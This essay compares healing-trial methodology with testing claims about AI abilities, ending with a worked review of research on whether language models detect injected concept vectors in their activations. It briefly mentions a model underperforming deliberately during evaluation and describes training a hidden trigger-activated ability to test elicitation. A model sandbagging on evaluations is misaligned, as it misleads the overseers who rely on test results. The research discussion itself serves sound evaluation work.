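In *The efficacy of "distant healing"* (2000), Astin and colleagues reviewed 23 randomized trials of prayer, Therapeutic Touch and other distant healing, with 2,774 patients in all. Healing did significantly better than the control treatment in 13 trials (57%), made no difference in nine and did worse in one. The reviewers thought these results merited further study.

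Luck alone is a poor explanation for 13 successes. If healing did nothing and each trial had one outcome, about one trial in 40 would significantly favor healing, so 13 successes would take about 520 trials. But the 1998 AIDS trial had eleven outcomes. If one success out of eleven is enough, and the outcomes are independent, a useless treatment will succeed 24% of the time, and about 54 trials would be enough. Weak blinding would further reduce the number of trials needed. So either healing works or many of the trials had faults that favored it.

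Edzard Ernst, a researcher of alternative medicine who had worked on the 2000 review, updated it in *Distant healing* (2003) with 17 newer studies, nine of them randomized. Most of the rigorous studies did not support healing, and Ernst concluded that the evidence had shifted against the idea that healing is more than a placebo. Two large later trials, EUHEALS and STEP, also found no significant benefit from healing or prayer.

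*A systematic review of the quality of research* (Crawford et al., 2003) covered studies dating back to the 1950s. About 70% of the 45 clinical studies and 62% of the 45 laboratory studies had positive results. Common problems included poor blinding, unreliable outcome measures and a lack of independent replication.

### One researcher's wounds

The research on Therapeutic Touch and wounds shows why independent replication matters. According to a response that Science-Based Medicine quotes, Cynthia Hutchison of Healing Touch International criticized the paper on Emily Rosa's experiment for ignoring a study by Daniel Wirth. In Wirth's experiments, a doctor made a small, uniform wound in each volunteer's upper arm, and some of the volunteers then received Therapeutic Touch.

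O'Mathúna and Ashford (2012), in *Therapeutic touch for healing acute wounds*, looked for every randomized trial on the subject and found four they could use, all by Wirth. Two favored Therapeutic Touch, one favored the controls, and one showed no significant difference. They wrote to Wirth twice, got no reply, and rated all four trials as having a high risk of bias.

Wirth's last wound study used the same method as an earlier successful one. *Therapeutic touch and wound healing* reports that after ten days, four of the control wounds had healed completely and none of the treated wounds had.

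Wirth later went to prison for fraud (Ernst, 2018, *Daniel P Wirth his dubious research*). Ernst doesn't say that the fraud involved the healing studies, so the conviction doesn't prove that the data were false, but it is a good reason not to rely on them until someone else replicates the results. Solfvin, Leskowitz and Benor (2005) also raised doubts in *Questions concerning the work of Daniel P. Wirth*, which appeared in an alternative medicine journal that had printed several of Wirth's papers.

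Wirth's papers still circulate despite the doubts about them. Ernst found nine on the medical database Medline, eight of them with no notice of withdrawal. A Reiki teacher commented under Ernst's post to ask for a video about the replication study, which the teacher used in class as "scientific validation of energy healing". That seems to be the study in which the controls healed better. Ernst also misremembered the results, writing that Wirth's trials had all been positive.

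### The newest reviews

Recent reviews still report many positive trials. *Awareness and Use of Reiki, Reiki Research, Energy Healing, and Complementary Medicine*, a favorable 2026 paper, cites 71 randomized trials of Reiki, 61 of them with positive or "partly positive" results. A trial with many outcomes can easily be partly positive. In *A rapid evidence assessment of recent therapeutic touch research*, 18 of 21 studies were positive, but only four had a low risk of bias. An earlier review, *A systematic review of the therapeutic effects of Reiki*, found 9 of 12 trials positive and rated 11 of the 12 "poor".

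*Therapeutic effects of Reiki on interventions for anxiety* (Guo, Long and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 trials with 824 people and found that Reiki reduced anxiety by 0.82 standard deviations, a large effect. But the trials' results varied widely, and only four trials described how they blinded the people assessing anxiety. One trial gave its patients massage as well as Reiki. Strangely, up to three sessions and six to eight sessions both worked very well, but four to six had no significant effect.

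Ernst (2024) criticizes a favorable Reiki meta-analysis in *A new review and meta analysis suggests that reiki demonstrated effectiveness*. Ernst objects that one of the studies was a small pilot that compared Reiki with resting, so it had no control for placebo effects.

*Efficacy of Biofield Therapies in Alleviating Pain and Reducing Symptoms* (Sá, Quitério and Pignataro Neto, 2026) is the most informative of the favorable reviews because it shows how much an effect can shrink. Across 14 trials, Reiki and similar therapies reduced pain by 0.72 standard deviations. Leaving out two unusual trials lowered this to 0.27, and adjusting for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature lowered it to 0.16. On a typical 100 mm pain scale, 0.16 is about 4 mm, which patients would hardly notice. Even 0.27 is about the effect Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche found for placebos compared with no treatment.

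One of the two excluded trials had 24 patients and a published confidence interval from −82 to 84 standard deviations. That looks like a misplaced decimal point, since a trial of that size would normally have an interval about a hundred times narrower. A trial with such a wide interval gets almost no weight in the average, so removing the other trial must account for nearly all of the drop from 0.72 to 0.27.

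Sá and colleagues also rated 79% of their 28 trials as having a high risk of bias in one area, mainly because patients and therapists knew who was getting the treatment. They rated only 25% as high risk overall, although under the rating tool they used, a trial that is high risk in any area normally counts as high risk overall. They do recommend that future trials use sham or other active controls.

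Reviews of studies in seriously ill patients are no more encouraging. Pontes-Gomes and Reis-Pina (2026), in *Reiki and Therapeutic Touch for symptom burden and quality of life*, found nine studies in palliative care, six of them without a control group. Four came from one hospital team and appear to describe only two groups of 16 children. In cancer care, *Bioenergy therapies as a complementary treatment* found no study in which Reiki did better than an active control for pain or nerve damage. Any benefit over passive controls was gone after seven days.

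The pattern even appears within one researcher's work. Ernst points out that Harald Walach, who led EUHEALS, had earlier helped run two other studies. A trial with a waiting list found a clear benefit, and a pilot with 14 diabetic patients and no control group found hints of a benefit. The benefit disappeared when Walach ran a large trial with blinded patients.

### A control group for science

If healing energy doesn't exist, these trials can still show how often research methods produce false positives, just as the placebo group in a drug trial shows how many patients recover without the drug. Allan Crossman made this argument about psychic powers in *Parapsychology*, an essay that calls the field "the control group for science".

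Scott Alexander developed the idea in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. A meta-analysis by the psychologist Daryl Bem and others had just combined 90 experiments on whether people can sense future events. The odds against getting its result by luck were billions to one. Alexander thought the result came from bad experimental technique rather than luck. If every experiment has the same flaw, larger samples and more replications only make the false result look more certain.

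Alexander's favorite example is a study by a believer, Marilyn Schlitz, and a skeptic, Richard Wiseman. They tested whether people react physically when someone secretly stares at them over a video link. They used the same laboratory, equipment and procedure, but only Schlitz found an effect. The sample was small and the result only just significant, so it may have been a coincidence, as Alexander conceded in the comments. But a similar bias appears in psychotherapy research, where whichever therapy the researcher prefers tends to do better by about 0.54 standard deviations.

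A believer in psychic powers who posted as Johann replied that treating good evidence for an effect as a sign of bad experiments leads to confirmation bias. He cited a survey in which 79% of parapsychology studies were double-blind, compared with 37% in medicine and 15% in psychology. He also pointed to telepathy experiments in which people chose the right answer 32% of the time across thousands of trials, when guessing would give 25%. He thought critics who can't find a flaw should take the effect seriously.

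Alexander answered by supposing that one meta-analysis in ten is badly flawed and that the chance of psychic powers being real is one in a thousand. Out of 1,000 worlds, about 100 would then have a flawed meta-analysis and one would have psychic powers. A positive result therefore raises the chance of psychic powers from 0.1% to about 1%, and the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 99%.

Better methods would change the answer, so this isn't confirmation bias. If only one such meta-analysis in 10,000 were flawed, the same result would make psychic powers about 91% likely. But Johann is right that critics can't use parapsychology to measure false positives and then use those false positives to prove that psychic powers don't exist. They need a separate reason to think psychic powers don't exist. For healing energy, the reasons include the lack of any physical sign of it and the failures in the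 best-blinded trials.

A healer's attention can really comfort a patient, so only healing trials with a good sham can serve as this kind of control group. The 57% and 86% success rates in healing reviews also can't be used directly as error rates for AI tests, which have different flaws and are published for different reasons.

### Why AI claims deserve a higher starting estimate

Language models often gain new abilities, whereas nobody has found a way for a hand to send healing energy. In 2025, the commenter who proposed the string-reversal test told the user that the chatbot couldn't solve famous open problems in mathematics, which was a fair point then. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of one such problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns which computations are too hard to approximate (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). Anyone who had dismissed every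 claim of this kind on principle would have been wrong.

The right starting estimate of how likely a claim is to be true depends on the claim. A prompt that improves a model's logic is plausible, because wording often affects answers. A chatbot that knows what its user is thinking, with no clues in the conversation, is about as plausible as telepathy. The plausibility of a claim that ChatGPT has alerted OpenAI's staff depends on whether OpenAI has built that feature, and has little to do with the model's intelligence.

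The test with 50 pairs of statements shows how much the starting estimate matters. With a pass mark of 34, a system that can spot the lie 75% of the time passes 90% of the time, and a guesser passes 0.77% of the time. If 10,000 claims were tested and every system was guessing, about 77 would still pass.

- If 0.1% of them are true, 10 systems have the ability and 9 of those pass. So do about 77 of the 9,990 guessers. A system that passes has a 9 in 86 chance of being real, or about 10%.
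- If 20% are true, 1,800 of the 2,000 real systems pass, along with about 62 of the 8,000 guessers. A system that passes is then about 97% likely to be real.

That calculation assumes that a system without the ability can pass only by luck. The table adds a 5% chance that the test leaks the answers, for instance through a file name, in which case any system can pass.

| Result | Chance the ability is real, starting from 0.1% | Starting from 20% |
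|---|---|---|
| One pass, no leak possible | 10% | 97% |
| Two passes, no leak possible | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| One pass, 5% chance of a leak | 1.6% | 80% |
| Two passes, with the same leak possible both times | 1.6% | 80% |
| One failure | 0.01% | 2.5% |

Repeating a test protects very well against luck but hardly at all against a leak that affects both tests. After a surprising pass, a better check is for someone else to write new questions and run them on a different setup. Two people who initially gave the claim a 0.1% and a 20% chance of being true may still disagree after one pass, and both can be reasoning correctly. A few independent tests should bring their estimates much closer together.

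### When a machine can check the answer

Some results can be checked without a sham control or a blinded grader. Lean, for example, is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language, and it gives the same result whether the person running it is hopeful or hostile. OpenAI released a Lean version of its Unique Games proof, so nobody had to judge whether the proof merely sounded convincing.

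People still have to check that the formal statement means what the claimant says it means. A chatbot could produce a valid proof of something much easier than the famous problem, and a user who can't read Lean might not notice. People also have to check that the proof doesn't assume what it is meant to prove. An expert can usually do both checks much faster than checking the whole argument.

A correct proof also doesn't show who or what came up with its key idea. A user might have suggested the decisive step in a long conversation, or the model might have found it in an obscure paper. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI proof's construction is completely new, so copying is unlikely. For a less famous result, the best evidence is a complete log of the prompts, or a new run that starts with only the problem and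 has no internet access.

A machine can't check why the model succeeded. The theorem is true whether or not a special prompt helped, so a user's claim that it did help still needs a comparison with the plain model and probably with a sham prompt.

### Why a model's failure says less than a healer's

The practitioners Emily Rosa tested said they already used their ability at work, and they had accepted the test conditions. Their failure therefore left little reason to think that the right instructions would have brought out the ability.

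A vague prompt, too little time or a missing tool can often hide an ability that a language model has. In the latest First Proof tests, for example, ProofCouncil's combination of public models solved more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. Anyone who had tested only single models would have underestimated what public models could do together. A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case a better prompt may not reveal the ability.

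Weak elicitation can make a failure nearly worthless as evidence. In the table above, one failure lowers a 20% estimate to 2.5%, but that calculation assumes that the test brings out the ability if it exists. If the prompts and tools have only a 40% chance of doing so, the same failure lowers the estimate only to about 14%.

Testers can check how good their elicitation is by training a copy of the model to show a known ability only after an unusual instruction. If they can't find that ability without being told the instruction, their failure to find the claimed one is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A simpler check is to include tasks that the model is known to manage with good prompting.

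The result also depends on the model version. Developers update models, sometimes under the same name, so a failure in March is weak evidence about a model released in October. It is safest to report a failure narrowly, by saying that this version, with these prompts and tools, did no better than guessing on a test that would have detected a 75% success rate nine times out of ten. Rosa's result is less likely to go out of date because nurses' hands don't change the way models do.

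### What testers gain from identical copies

AI tests are easier to control and repeat than healing trials. A tester can run thousands of trials and compare how identical copies of a model respond to prompts that differ by a single word. A tester who has the model's files can also save the exact version and run it again years later. Models that a company hosts are harder to preserve, and even a saved model's answers may vary unless the tester fixes its random settings.

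Copies of a model also make it possible to test the evaluators. Alexander describes an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal sent the same kind of rats to two laboratories, but told one that its rats were bred for intelligence and the other that its rats were bred to be dull. The "intelligent" rats did much better on learning tasks. An AI tester can likewise label two copies of one model "awakened" and "ordinary" and give both to the people who will run the real test. If the "awakened" copy scores higher, the difference comes from the people or from luck, and more runs will show which.

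Running thousands of trials can make tiny differences look important. On 10,000 pairs of statements, a score of 51.5% is three standard errors above guessing, and a guesser would do that well only about once in 700 attempts. The cause could be a very weak ability or a very small leak. In the comments on Alexander's post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested not believing in weak effects without a theory behind them, however statistically significant they are. Others replied that this would mean ignoring aspirin's small but valuable effect on heart disease. A score of 51.5% is still a failure for a chatbot that supposedly reads people's minds, even if the effect is real, because the claim was for a much stronger ability.

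### When excuses make a claim untestable

A claimant who fails should be allowed to suggest a reason. With AI, the reason may well be correct, and testing it may take only an afternoon. If a user says the tester's wording was too cold, the user can write a warmer prompt for the tester to run on new questions. If the user says the model needed a calculator, the tester can provide one, as long as the plain model gets one too.

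An excuse for a failed test is useful if it leads to a specific change and a prediction that the next test will succeed. The excuses in Wirth's 1994 report on an unsuccessful wound study fall far short of this. Ernst reproduces the report's list of possible causes, which includes ineffective healers, the dampening effect of plastic, the type of dressing, the distance, and what the healers believed about the distance. Each could lead to a new experiment, but together they could explain away almost any failure.

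Some defenders of psychic powers claim that skeptics, or even public experiments, suppress the effect. One commenter on Alexander's post wrote that if the stranger of these theories are right, the best way to study psychic powers might be to experiment alone and promise never to tell anyone the results.

A claim about an AI has become untestable when its defender can't name a test it would have to pass. If a user says that an awakened chatbot hides its ability whenever anyone keeps score, then chatbots with and without the ability should get the same results. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so no score can count for or against the claim, including the impressive ones the user remembers. The tester can reasonably stop there and leave the user to propose a test. If the user later names a new version, a fixed prompt and a score that would prove them wrong, that is a new claim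 and deserves a new test.

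## A worked case: can a language model sense its own internal states?

Lindsey (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in an experiment much like Emily Rosa's hidden-hand test, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, altered the activity inside a model and asked whether it detected anything. The best models reported the change correctly about one time in five. Anthropic first published the work in October 2025, and other researchers soon repeated the experiment, extended it or looked for other explanations of the results.

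### Writing a thought into a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and adjusts them in dozens of layers before picking its next word. Concept injection changes those numbers directly.

1. Record the activations at one layer just before the model answers "Tell me about bread."
2. Do the same for 100 other words and take the average.
3. Subtract the average from the bread activations. What remains is a concept vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents what is particular to bread.
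4. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer while the model works on a different prompt.

The different prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. It then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. It never mentions bread. The control trials use the same prompt without an injection, so they are null items, and the prompt creates the same expectations in both kinds of trial.

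An answer counted as a success only if it made sense, named the right word or something close to it, and claimed detection before using the word. This ruled out an answer in which the model denied any injected thought, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters" and only then reported noticing something odd.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. With no injection, the released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. In Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Lindsey said the interesting thing was that this behavior had emerged without training.

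### Does injection just make a model say yes?

A model normally answers "no" to the detection question with great confidence. An injection that scrambles its activations may make the model less sure of everything and more likely to say "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to these questions more often.

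Smaller models do worse on this control. *Introspection or confusion?*, a critical post, reports that in Mistral 22B and several smaller models, injection affected answers to a control question in the same way as answers to the question about thoughts. *Introspection or entropy?* also found that injection made open models more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions. Noise is enough to explain why such models say "yes" to the question about thoughts. Outsiders can't run the same check on Opus 4.1 because Anthropic doesn't give them access to its activations.

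*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. The models again showed little bias toward "yes" on plain factual questions. Lederman and Mahowald then wrote harder controls in the same format as the injection prompt. In one, the researcher claims to be able to give the model the feeling of having hands. In another, the prompt says that Donald Trump may be injecting thoughts into a cow.

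At one of the most effective settings, Qwen reported feeling hands 29% of the time and confirmed the cow story in 16% of its coherent answers. Without an injection, it always rejected the cow story. So an injection combined with this format produces many false "yes" answers, though Qwen answered "yes" to the real question more often, 30% to 60% of the time.

At many other layers, when Qwen's own activations had received an injection, it was about as likely to report one in a different model as in itself. Qwen had no information about the other model, so its reports about itself at those layers are poor evidence that it sensed anything.

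Lederman and Mahowald at first took the gap at the remaining layers as a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about Qwen itself also lowered the detection rate. They still think the models can detect injections.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked for the explanation inside another open model, Gemma 3 27B. They tested 1,000 pairs, each made up of a vector and its exact opposite, built from concepts that the model often detected. In 23% of the pairs, both vectors triggered detection. Opposite vectors can't both push the model along a single "yes" direction, so such a push may contribute to detection but can't fully explain it.

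### Sensing the change or reading the output

A model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer from the text, as any reader could, that someone had tampered with it. Requiring the model to claim detection before it writes such a word excludes the obvious cases. Lederman and Mahowald went further by stopping the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen wrote anything, and its detection rate hardly changed.

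The researchers also tried the reverse by replacing the model's reply "Ok." with a stray word, such as "Bread," before the detection question. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one, so a strange word in the conversation was not enough to cause a false claim.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the injection before asking the question. The probability of a "yes" still rose by as much as 39 percentage points, while answers to questions with obvious answers shifted by less than 0.2. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But answers to questions the model often gets wrong shifted by up to 26 points, and under several conditions they shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. The injection may therefore act partly by making the model less certain, which would most affect its answers to questions it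 was already unsure about.

Lindsey's most convincing answer to the "yes" problem comes from a different experiment, which forced a model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. Injecting the bread vector before the forced reply made the model more likely to accept the word as intended. Injecting a random word's vector had less effect, and injecting the bread vector after the reply did not have this effect. The random word is a good sham because it disturbs the model in much the same way but has the wrong content.

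In other apparent cases of self-knowledge, researchers found that an outside reader did as well as the model. *In-Context Neurofeedback (2026)* describes an earlier finding that models estimate their own temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choices are) from the style of their text, and that another model can do so just as well. But *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, describes a model that was trained to predict its own behavior and did so better than a second model trained on the same data. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed.

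### Qwen's apples

Models are much better at detecting an injection than at identifying it. At its best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 54% of coherent answers, but it didn't name the right concept in more than 14% at any layer. Lederman and Mahowald counted 4,733 wrong guesses by Qwen, and 3,542 of them (75%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%.

Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, while the right ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the injection stopped before the answer began, correct naming fell sharply at the later layers, but detection didn't. These results suggest that the model first detects something unusual and then guesses what it is, and that the injection, if still running, pushes the guess toward the right word.

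Naming the word is therefore weaker evidence that a model senses its internal states than it seems, because adding a bread vector makes a model likely to talk about bread whatever the question is. *Did I See It or Think It? (2026)* tested models that also process images, comparing how often they named the concept when asked about their thoughts and when the injection alone was steering them. Among the models that followed the instructions, only Gemma 3 27B named it more often when asked about its thoughts.

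The two sides mostly agree on this point. Lindsey also considers the noticing more interesting than the naming, and Macar and colleagues found that largely separate parts of the model handle the two. But this distinction makes the original 20% hard to interpret, because that figure counts only answers that got the word right and so leaves out trials where the model detected something but wrongly said "apple".

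### An injected state or merely an unusual one?

Even if a model detects that its state is odd, it may not detect that someone has altered its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two using a "gaslight" condition. They injected nothing and instead added text telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's result, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they often reported an injection on the gaslight trials. When Singh and colleagues added "the text was manipulated" as a third option, Llama did little better than chance and favored "injection", while Qwen favored "no intervention". Singh and colleagues concluded that the original result could come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

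This objection is strong against the claim that a model can tell when someone has tampered with its activations. It is weaker against the claim that a model can sense an unusual internal state, because a prompt about an obsession also produces an unusual state. Singh and colleagues themselves note that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from.

They also argue that no score can prove that a model monitors itself. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number grew too large could detect injections reliably, but few people would call that introspection. To show that a model does monitor itself, researchers would have to look at how it produces the report.

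Some studies have started to identify the components behind these reports. Macar and colleagues found components in Gemma that promote a default "no", and others that respond to injected vectors and switch the first group off. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection (2026)* kept the visible text fixed, changed the hidden states, and identified components that affect whether and where a model reports a change. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection (2026)* found that components used to detect anomalies also help a model report signals that arise naturally. This is encouraging because ordinary chatbot use doesn't involve injected vectors, but the paper leaves open whether models have access to anything an outsider could not work out.

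### Eight models at chance

In the best-controlled test so far, Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), no model reported changes to its activations better than chance. The study altered the activations of eight open models, for example by adding noise or scaling parts of them up or down, and took more than 78,000 measurements. In the pooled data, a randomly chosen real trial got a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham trial 50.07% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

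Ferrara paired every real trial with a sham and added two further controls. One was a random disturbance, which in some tests was matched to do about as much damage as the real one. The other was a separate copy of the model that saw only the visible text. Ferrara also trained a model to report such changes, and it classified all 100 real trials and all 100 shams correctly. This showed that the test could detect a real effect, as the narcotic group did in Meehan's trial.

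But one of the eight models gave the same answer on every usable trial, so its answers could not have revealed an ability even if it had one. Its stated confidence did differ between real and sham trials, and ranked a real and a sham trial correctly about 65% of the time. A simple classifier could also read the changes from the activations of two models, with 75% and 96% accuracy, although the models' answers didn't reflect this information.

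Weak elicitation may be one reason. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this training also suppresses true reports. When they removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In another version of the test, *All Quiet on the Neural Front (2026)* found that models almost never reported an injected "pain state" more often than matched controls did, although researchers could train them to name it without error.

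Ferrara's result shows that an ability found in one model with one kind of injection can't be assumed to appear in other models or with other kinds of injection. It doesn't refute Lindsey's result, because Ferrara tested much smaller models than Claude Opus and the changes were not concept vectors.

### Checking the test step by step

The table applies the steps used for healing trials to this research.

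| Step | What the studies did well | What they missed | What a stronger test would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Lindsey set out what counts as a success | "Noticing" can mean detecting any change, an odd state or a particular concept | One meaning, and a result that would refute it |
| Routes of expectation | The same prompt with and without injection | The researcher chose the prompt, layer and strength | Several prompts, run by a script |
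| Sham | No-injection trials, "no" questions, random vectors and gaslight prompts | No study of a large model used all of them | All of them together, plus a reader who sees only the text |
| Blinding | The text didn't show the model which trials were real | The judge knew the injected word | A judge who has to pick the word from a list |
| Pass mark | *Did I See It or Think It?* retested its settings on new concepts | Lindsey reported the best of many settings | A mark fixed in advance, on new words |
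| Interpretation | Lindsey called the ability highly unreliable and drew no conclusion about consciousness | Outsiders can't repeat the test on Claude | An independent team with access to the model |

The right sham depends on which claim is being tested. A random vector is a fair sham for the claim that a model recognizes the concept of bread. But if the claim is that the model notices any change, a random vector is a real change, and detecting it is a success. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were much stronger than the usual concept vectors. That result slightly supports the claim that the model notices any change, and slightly weakens the claim that it recognizes particular concepts.

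The weakness in blinding would be easy to fix. Lindsey asked another Claude model to judge whether the answer described an injected thought about, for example, bread "or a closely related concept". A judge that has been told the target can read it into a vague answer. Lederman and Mahowald told their judge to be very lenient, found that it was sometimes too lenient, and switched to searching for the exact word in some of their analyses. Lindsey used a better method in a separate experiment, where the judge had to choose which of ten words was closest to the model's answer without being told which was correct.

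Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength and reported the best combination, but luck is still a very poor explanation for the result. If injection made no difference, ten successes in 50 injected trials and no false alarms in 100 others would happen about once in 100,000 tries. Searching through 100 combinations would raise the probability only to about one in 1,000.

The search does make the 20% less certain, though. Ten successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate from 11% to 33%, and the best result among many settings is usually partly due to luck. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports a success rate of 38% on the 50 concepts used to choose the settings and 33% on 100 new ones. The false-alarm rate was 3 in 972.

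Lindsey could easily have set a pass mark, for example by fixing the layer and strength, testing 50 new words and requiring at least six successes. A model with a true success rate of 20% would pass this test 95% of the time. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, but a model with a success rate of only 3% would pass just 0.4% of the time.

### How the result differs from Rosa's

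Rosa's practitioners failed their test, but Opus 4.1 did better than its controls. Its result is closer to that of the untrained volunteers who could locate a hidden hand until researchers blocked its heat. Like blocking the heat, the cow question, the gaslight prompt and the early end to the injection are attempts to rule out an ordinary explanation. Under these controls, little of the effect remains in some small models, but part of it remains in the largest open models. No outside team has tried these controls on Claude.

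Lindsey also makes a weaker claim than the practitioners Rosa tested, who claimed a reliable ability. Lindsey claims only that a model sometimes notices its own internal states, and a few failures can't refute that.

An ability this unreliable has limited practical use, even if it is genuine. Suppose an injection is present half the time, and a model reports 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm. A "yes" would be conclusive, but a "no" would lower the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%. Anyone who wants to know whether something has changed inside a model would do better to examine its activations than to ask it.
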